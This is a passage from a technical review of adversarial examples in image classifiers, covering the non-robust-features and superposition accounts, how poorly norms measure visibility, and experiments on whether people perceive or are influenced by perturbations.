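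The method itself may partly produce the correlation. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a class lies close to every starting point, the search stops after a short move, and the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise. A high participation ratio could be a result of the short distances instead of their cause. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower this dimension, so the comparison can't show whether lowering it would make a network more robust.

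## What does the network respond to that people ignore?

Geometry explains how a small change can move a network's score a long way, but not what the change consists of. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that predict the right label, and that a network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns as readily as the shapes people look at. On this account, an adversarial perturbation replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another. A later explanation, superposition, attributes the weakness to the network itself, which stores more features than it can keep separate.

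### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. They then sort features by two tests:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to agree with the label.
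- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image.
- A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Fawzi and colleagues' striped images contain both kinds of feature. Suppose the stripes have brightness 0.1 and 0.9, and every pixel is 0.01 brighter in the vertical class and 0.01 darker in the horizontal one. A feature based on average brightness can then equal 1 for every vertical image and −1 for every horizontal one, so its usefulness is 1. An adversary who may change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse this feature, lowering its usefulness to −1. A feature based on stripe direction also has a usefulness of 1, but the same adversary can lower it only to 0.95.

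Nothing in ordinary training favors the stripes, since both features predict the label perfectly. This is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. People decided that a brightness change of 0.02 shouldn't matter, and the training data doesn't reflect that decision.

### The relabelling experiment

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

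1. Train an ordinary network on normal images.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class t and find a small perturbation that makes the network answer t.
3. Label the altered image t, although a person would still see the original class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on normal images with their correct labels.

They chose t either at random or by a fixed rule, such as replacing each class with the next one on the list, so that all cats are labelled "deer". The table gives accuracy on normal test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

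| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the new network was right more than four times as often as the 10% expected from guessing. Under the fixed rule, one might have expected accuracy below 10%, because a network that learned what people see in the pictures would call every new cat a deer. The only clue to the correct use of the labels was a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness steps per value.

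The striped images show how this can happen. The perturbation darkens a vertical image by 0.02 per pixel, and the image is relabelled "horizontal". In the relabelled set, dark images are therefore "horizontal" and bright ones "vertical", as in the normal data, but the stripes run in the opposite direction to the label. A network trained on this set classifies every normal image correctly if it learns brightness and incorrectly if it learns stripes. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped with normal images.

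Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features from a training set. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with some robustness. When they made the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness. The training method was the same both times, so the training data must affect robustness.

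However, the robustness was limited. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran a replication on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), they measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features.

### What else could explain the result?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the experiment, with replies. One concern was that visible features had leaked into the perturbations. A push towards "deer" might add a faint trace of a real deer, which would be informative when the labels are otherwise random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, so leakage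 explains part of that result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which is close to the ImageNet figure, but the published CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) Trained on the fixed-rule set, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they designed the fixed rule partly to prevent leakage, since it makes the robust features point to a wrong class. The 43.7% figure is therefore more convincing, although it is lower.

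Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), points out a problem with the definitions: a feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it combines a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class. The network would then do badly on normal images, so such features can't explain the experiment's result.

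Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it had misclassified, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on normal test images. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, such as "8" for a dress. A second network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then classified 91% of real digits correctly.

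Wallace sees both this and the relabelling experiment as distillation, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned to another. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but say the labels pass on features. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and that association also helps identify real frogs. Wallace's result weakens the argument from surprise, because it shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels isn't unique to adversarial examples. Another comment found that a new network learns nothing useful from some perturbations, which Wallace's result doesn't explain.

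### Perturbations without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for perturbations that would exploit flaws in only one network. He lowered that network's loss for the wrong class while keeping ten other networks confident of the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 under the fixed rule. In the table, "shifted" accuracy counts an answer as right if it follows the wrong labels, such as "deer" for a normal image of a cat.

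| Perturbations | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time but hardly transferred to other networks, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned what a person would expect from the images and their labels. A perturbation can therefore fool a network without containing useful features of the new class. These perturbations may still contain features of the original class, because the search favored changes that kept the other ten networks confident in that class. Those features could explain some of the high shifted accuracy.

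Engstrom and colleagues say that their networks learned the non-robust features in preference to the robust ones. In the PGD rows for Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test, the networks favored the robust features, 40.4% to 23.7%, so the preference seems to depend on the attack and the budget.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns for a network to learn. Every image is all white or all black, with a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule gives the same answer after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

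Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs won't remove those. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations didn't transfer to other networks, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, which supports their view that transfer comes from shared features.

#### Which kind is the smallest change?

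Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. If the average changes as much as it would between real images of the two classes, they conclude that the perturbation altered features of the data. If it hardly changes, they call the example an adversarial bug.

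This measure defines a feature by whether it affects other networks, so it can't show independently that features cause transfer. But Crawford and colleagues also checked it against random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples built to avoid transfer went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

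At small budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs, but past a certain budget most of them manipulated features. An image's smallest perturbation is therefore more likely than a typical PGD perturbation to be a bug, and the relabelling experiment, which used PGD with a fixed budget, may be weaker evidence about minimal changes than about larger ones. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum.

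### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in the data, not how a network stores them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer with a few hundred neurons can represent thousands of features, each as a direction in the space of the neurons' outputs. There can't be more perpendicular directions than neurons, so some of the directions overlap. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

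aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference. In a normal image few features are active at once, so it stays small.

An adversary can activate features in combinations that normal images never contain. Suppose that feature j has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 others. Changing each of those 100 features by 0.05 in the right direction adds 0.5 to the reading for j, although j itself hasn't changed. Tiny effects add up here just as they do in the linear explanation, but this account also suggests that a network has so many small, unwanted weights because they come with storing more features.

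The two accounts differ on where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

#### Toy networks

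In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, so they could control superposition, the storing of more features than dimensions, by changing how often features were active in the data. The networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in one pair of networks they compared, it roughly halved the average interference between features.

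Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier in which each entry of the input is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They could compute the true label of any altered input, and they counted an attack as successful only if that label stayed the same. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension increased.

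They also report that PGD's perturbations closely matched the best direction predicted from the overlaps, with cosines from 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the toy network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the gap between two logits. PGD would roughly follow that gradient with or without superposition.

#### Networks for photographs

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between classes in the final layer to predict how an attack from "truck" to "car" would affect other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrow layer is artificial, and accuracy was only 59% with two dimensions, compared with 89% with ten. But a stronger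 penalty on large weights also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, in networks without a narrow layer.

These correlations show that overlaps influence the side effects of an attack, but not how much the overlaps shrink the perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Researchers can't count the features in full-sized networks directly, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD perturbations raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351.

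*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports results that conflict with the simplest version of the account, which predicts that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The estimated number of features rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

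So a network can become more robust while storing more features, which means the amount of superposition alone can't explain how vulnerable a network is. Gorton and Lewis had already noticed that toy networks with equal amounts of superposition could differ in robustness. Interference could still be a cause, because the features in the more robust network might overlap in less harmful ways.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts. In a toy dataset with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, which Elimadi had designated as non-robust. Ordinary training sometimes kept all 100. The dataset made it very likely that adversarial training would drop the weak features, because none of them could exceed 0.2, while the adversary's budget works out at about 1, several times what it needs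 to erase or fake any one of them. The experiment illustrates how removing non-robust features could reduce superposition, but it doesn't show whether this happens with photographs.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

The table sets out what each account implies. Its last column covers flaws that belong to one trained network, like those that Nakkiran exploited.

| Question | Non-robust features | Superposition | Bugs of one network |
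|---|---|---|---|
| When do perturbations transfer? | When networks learn the same fragile patterns | When networks arrange their features at similar angles | Hardly ever |
| Does more data of the same kind help? | No, since the patterns really predict the label | Not while features outnumber dimensions | Often, if the cause is overfitting |
| How do perturbations look on adversarially trained networks? | More like the new class | Less like a jumble of unrelated features | No clear prediction |

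#### Transfer

Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction by training five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on normal images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled an ordinary network with that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend.

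In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, how often attacks transferred from one network to another depended on which features tended to occur together. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when features occurred in pairs, and to 98% when a single pattern linked them all. But the data determines which features occur together, so both accounts predict more transfer between networks with similar training data, and transfer rates alone can't distinguish the two.

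Stevinson and colleagues also prove that in their linear setting only the angles between features matter. If one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same change to the input works best on both, but a change made directly to the internal activity would need to be rotated as well. This fits *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which found that attacks on the input generally transferred between networks, while the transfer of attacks on internal representations depended on whether the networks had similar internal geometry.

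Several recent studies find that adversarially trained networks share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), perturbations transferred better among such networks than between other pairs of networks, even across architectures, and plain PGD did about as well as a specialised transfer attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that these networks rely on recognisable parts of objects, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts should affect many of them.

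Studies disagree about how well perturbations computed on robust networks fool ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* finds that perturbations from adversarially trained networks fool a wide range of other networks, but *RobustBlack* (2024) finds that attacks on ordinary networks become less effective when the source network is very robust. The degree of robustness may explain the difference, since a moderately robust source could still use many of the patterns that ordinary networks rely on.

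Which shared features matter for transfer also seems to depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same architecture for one attack, and more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data for another. The paper's explanation is that different attacks exploit different shared weaknesses, but this remains a guess because it didn't measure features or gradients.

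#### More training data

There is less evidence on the role of data. Nakkiran's black and white squares show that overfitting can cause vulnerability, and Engstrom and colleagues note that the problem disappears without wrong labels or overfitting. For photographs, the relabelling experiment suggests that adding more images of the same kind would leave the non-robust features in place, because those features help the network classify unseen images. This is an inference, since the experiment changed the content of the images, not their number. A direct test would be to train networks on increasingly large sets of ordinary photographs and measure how Δ(x) changes, first with networks of a fixed size and then with larger ones. If superposition is the main cause, widening the network should reduce its vulnerability even without more data.

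#### Perturbations on adversarially trained networks

Ilyas and colleagues derive their third prediction from a simple model with two bell-shaped classes. For example, the class averages might be (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with the two coordinates varying independently with variances of 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates are then equally useful, because each average is one standard deviation from zero in each coordinate. Dividing each coordinate of the first average by its variance gives the best classifier's gradient, (1, 10). The smallest perturbation therefore changes almost only the second coordinate, where the class averages are closer, and is at 79 degrees to the line between the averages.

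Adversarial training replaces each variance s with a larger one,

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ shrinks as the adversary's budget grows. With λ = 10 the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.73). The angle falls to about 35 degrees, so the perturbation now moves the image much more directly towards the other class.

Observations of real networks agree with the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gradients of adversarially trained networks looked more meaningful to people. *Defense That Attacks* found that such networks respond more to objects and less to local texture. Crawford and colleagues report that attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mainly manipulated features only once the budget reached about 32/255, and that the network also resisted bugs at small budgets.

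Superposition could explain the same change in appearance, because with less interference an attack would have fewer unrelated features to exploit. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, attacks on the robust versions activated few extra features. This is harder to extend to real networks, because Bereska and colleagues found that some became more robust while their estimated number of features grew.

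## Why does the altered image look the same to people?

An adversarial example can "look the same" as the original in three senses. People may be unable to detect any change, they may notice a change but still recognise the object, or the change may not influence them at all. The smallest perturbations are usually too faint to detect. Larger ones are often visible, including some within the budgets researchers commonly use, but most leave the object recognisable. Perturbations probably do influence people, since experiments have measured small shifts in people's choices.

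### Less than one brightness step

DeepFool's perturbations for ImageNet photographs average about a quarter of a brightness step, assuming that the photographs' values have a root-mean-square of half the full range and that the perturbation sizes are given relative to ordinary pixel values. Many ImageNet networks first subtract an average colour from every image, which lowers the root-mean-square. If the sizes are relative to the values after this subtraction, and the root-mean-square is then a quarter of the full range, the perturbations average about an eighth of a step.

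Image files normally store values in whole steps, so the effect of rounding depends on how the change is spread over the image. If every value changes by exactly a quarter of a step, rounding restores the original image and therefore its original label. If one value in sixteen changes by a full step and the rest stay the same, the perturbation has the same ℓ2 length, but rounding doesn't affect it. Most real perturbations lie between these two cases. Rounding removes their changes of less than half a step and enlarges those between half a step and a full step.

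When rounding stopped an adversarial example from fooling the network, Carlini and Wagner searched nearby valid images, changing one pixel value at a time and keeping the changes that helped most. This search never failed for any of their attacks.

They also report that they could give a photograph any label they wanted on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Nobody could see such a change. This restriction is tighter than an ℓ∞ budget of one step, because flipping the lowest bit turns 200 into 201 but 201 into 200. The adversary can choose which values to flip, but not which way each one moves. If about half of the values would move in the useful direction, flipping those has about half the effect of moving every value one step in its best direction.

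The claim about "any" label is probably too broad. Carlini and Wagner's average ℓ∞ change on this network was 0.004, or about one step, when any wrong label counted as success. It was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01, or two and a half steps, for the hardest targets, so at least some targeted changes must have altered more than the lowest bit.

### What the eye misses

A change that does reach the screen still has to exceed the viewer's contrast threshold, the smallest difference in brightness that a person can reliably detect. The threshold varies across an image. *Just-noticeable-difference* models, which engineers first developed for image compression, estimate how much each part of an image can change before people notice. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) lists three effects that these models describe:

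- Luminance sensitivity is the effect of the background's brightness. One step is 0.8% of a pixel value of 128 but 10% of a value of 10, so the same change can be easier to see in a dark area.
- Contrast masking is the effect of texture. A change of a few steps is harder to see in grass or fur than in a clear sky.
- Frequency masking is the effect of patterns of a similar scale. Fine stripes, for example, hide other fine detail better than they hide a broad shadow.

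The paper uses such models to put larger changes where people are less likely to notice them. A norm can't be used to choose those places, because a change in the sky adds as much to it as an equal change in the grass.

The eye also gets much less detail than the network. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees of the visual field. A picture on a screen can easily be 14 degrees wide, as theirs were, so a person sees most of it blurred at any given moment, whereas the network receives every pixel equally sharply.

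The perturbation also has no recognizable shape for a viewer to look for. Elsayed and colleagues note that people see no meaningful structure in the perturbation that turned "panda" into "gibbon", even when it is magnified. People might notice a faint outline of a gibbon because its parts would form a familiar shape, but faint noise looks like camera grain or compression artifacts, which people have learned to ignore.

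Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that some perturbations are too small for a monitor to display and others are too fine for the eye to see. In either case, the viewer's brain never receives the information that the network receives. They conclude that when people still see a panda, this is weak evidence that they recognise objects differently from a network.

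### Norms are poor measures of visibility

Three changes to a 224 by 224 pixel colour image show how badly norms predict what people can see. The last one shifts the brightness gradually, from four steps darker than the original at the left edge to four steps brighter at the right, rounded to whole steps.

| Change | Pixels changed (ℓ0) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value one step brighter | 50,176 | 590 | 1.52 | 0.004 |
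| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Gradual brightening from left to right | about 44,000 | about 1,180 | about 3.6 | 0.016 |

The white pixel is the only change a person is likely to see. It is by far the smallest change under ℓ0 and ℓ1, about the same size as the uniform brightening under ℓ2, and the largest only under ℓ∞.

The gradual brightening is hard to see because the eye responds weakly to slow changes across an image. An adversary could exploit this by using only smooth perturbations, which can be larger without being noticeable. But smooth patterns are a small part of all possible perturbations, and by Fawzi and colleagues' rule, an adversary restricted to them needs a larger perturbation to fool the network. The rule assumes random directions, so it's only a rough guide here, but it suggests that smoothness helps only if the adversary can hide a much larger change.

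Goodfellow (2018) uses handwritten digits in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* to argue against ℓ2. Under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. For example, one 7 was an ℓ2 distance of 3.2 from a 9. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a distance of 8.4, though the digit may stay readable. The 7 and the 9 differ by almost the full range from black to white in at least one pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would allow the noise but not the 9. Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

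Two images can also look alike when the norm of their difference is large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, cite images that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. After one such change, a network classified a dog as a cat, though a person would barely notice the difference. The change altered at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values, at least one of them by 0.87 or more.

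#### Perceptual distances

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is designed to match human judgement more closely by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas. Identical images score 1. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM is also seriously wrong for some images. An image and a slightly shifted and rotated copy of it scored only 0.36. A portrait of Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with Daniel Craig's face, but only 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

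LPIPS, another perceptual distance, compares the activity that two images produce inside a trained neural network, on the assumption that images that look alike to people produce similar activity. Adversarial examples are a problem for this assumption, because they look like the originals to people but produce very different activity in a network. Sharif and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called them "particularly disappointing" for this reason. An adversary who has the weights of the network inside LPIPS could presumably fool LPIPS too, making it rate two images as very different when they look the same, or as similar when they look different.

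Sharif and colleagues conclude that no measure is good enough to replace tests on people.

### Can people detect the change?

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) gave an early estimate of when perturbations become visible as their size increases. Those from the fast gradient sign method became visible at an ℓ∞ size of about 15 steps, but those from the L-BFGS penalty method only at about 100. At that point, the average change per pixel was about 15 for both methods. Unlike the fast method, L-BFGS makes a few large changes and many small ones, so for these perturbations the average was a better guide to visibility than the maximum.

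In a larger experiment, people noticed much smaller changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, the original and four perturbed with ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. People almost always missed the one-step perturbations, but they detected most of the four-step ones and over 80% of the eight-step ones.

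Four fifths of the images were altered, but a habit of always answering "altered" can't explain the results, because the same people missed the faintest perturbations. They had seen examples of altered images and could compare several versions of the same bird, which gave them some advantage over an ordinary viewer. A change of eight steps may therefore escape a viewer who isn't looking for it, but this widely used budget isn't generally invisible.

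A network can fail on changes well below the level that people notice. On the same collection of bird photographs, an undefended ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of the originals correctly, but only 0.15% after perturbations of at most one step.

Visibility also depends on where the adversary puts the change. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that alters only a small patch, choosing its position and contents to make it hard to see. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared originals with altered images. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs, versus 94.5% for a cruder patch attack called MPGD. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% is the share of pairs in which they were confident enough to pick the right image. They might have beaten chance if forced to choose.

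Detection tests also don't show whether a change people can't detect affects the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) investigates this with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, focusing on regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Because the effect of targeted perturbations on brain responses is unknown, most of its analyses use perturbations of size 5, which people couldn't detect in a pilot experiment.

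### Do people still see the same object?

A visible perturbation can still leave the object easy to recognise. Sharif and colleagues tested whether limiting the perturbation's norm guarantees this. They asked 399 people, in separate groups, to name the digit or object in small images. Some saw originals, some saw adversarial examples designed to look unchanged, and others saw adversarial examples designed to mislead people as well as the network. The table shows how often people gave the original's correct label.

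| Images and size of change | Originals | Designed to look unchanged | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's answer. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm produced images with low similarity to the originals, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM). Changes of the same size can therefore affect people very differently, depending on how the adversary uses them.

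These changes were much larger than the smallest ones that fool an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.33 to make an undefended CIFAR-10 network choose a random target class, about an eighteenth of the size in this test. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps. Sharif and colleagues attacked two defended networks, and they acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

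Later evidence suggests that fooling people with such small changes is at least difficult. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that people classifying single altered photographs made few errors even at ε = 16 steps. However, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports some small images whose apparent class changed within eight steps.

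### Do perturbations influence people at all?

#### Brief viewing

A perturbation might slightly influence people even when they can name the object correctly. Elsayed and colleagues tested for this by making the task difficult. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, each followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

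Elsayed and colleagues designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details that people never see. At ε = 32 steps, the perturbations were visible, but a person with enough time would generally still see the original animal. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept its size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks.

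Most people made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Elsayed and colleagues used three pairs of classes, and many people took part in more than one. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and class pair. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same numbers of participants, probably the same data, in which the upright perturbations raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points.

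To test whether people made more errors only because the perturbation made the animal harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answers were wrong. For example, people had to call an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the adversary's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. A perturbation that only obscured the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other. However, the effect was clear only when people answered quickly, and these perturbations were even stronger, at 40 steps.

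When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Even with unlimited time, a visible perturbation can cover features that distinguish a cat from a dog, which may explain part of the extra errors.

#### Unlimited viewing and fainter changes

Veerabadran and colleagues then designed experiments that needed neither brief viewing nor strong perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like a certain class. The object in the photograph couldn't settle the answer because it was the same in both versions. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants and used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The comparisons differed, and so did the other possible explanations for the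 result:

| The two versions | Example of a question | What else might explain people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more or less cat-like to networks | Which is more like a cat? | One version may be sharper |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more like a cat? | One version may look more distorted |
| An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and another towards a different wrong class | Which is more like a cat? | The question is odd, so people may interpret it differently |

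In all three experiments, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured slightly more than half the time. Averaged over the four sizes, they chose it between 53% and 55% of the time in the first experiment and between 55% and 57% in the other two. The last comparison is the most convincing because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures when the question named the other class, and neither sharpness nor distortion would explain that difference.

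At ε = 2, people in the last experiment followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable effect. We would expect the same result if the perturbation determined 4 choices in 100 and people guessed on the other 96. A neural network that hadn't been used to compute the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of trials, which by the same calculation means the perturbations determined about 71 choices in 100.

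It also doesn't show that the smallest perturbations influence people, because nobody in these experiments saw one. Veerabadran and colleagues computed their perturbations on several networks at once, so these probably contained patterns that many networks respond to. The smallest perturbation for one network may exploit a flaw that no other network has, as Nakkiran's perturbations did, and at a quarter of a step it may be too small for a screen to display.

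Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. In another experiment, with perturbations of 16 steps, people preferred those from a transformer to those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' idea that perturbations can contain real features of the new class, if people can use some of those features too. Veerabadran and colleagues also worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make them look more or less trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

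#### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out which label a network gave to an adversarial image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using abstract patterns, altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch and objects with a strange texture. In every experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

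Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that these percentages count people who beat chance by any margin. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded people would have agreed with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated how often people actually chose the network's label:

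| Images | Labels to choose from | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered texture | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The agreement was still above chance, but much of it seems to come from colours and simple shapes. One pattern that a network classified as a volcano contained a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other labels are unrelated, but not if they include "lighter" and "table lamp". When Dujmović and colleagues used such competing labels for ten of the images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

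Neither study contradicts the view that the smallest perturbations are invisible, because nearly all of these images had patterns that people could see. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Similarly, a person who picks the more cat-like omelette doesn't take it for a cat.

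#### Shared sensitivities and shared categories

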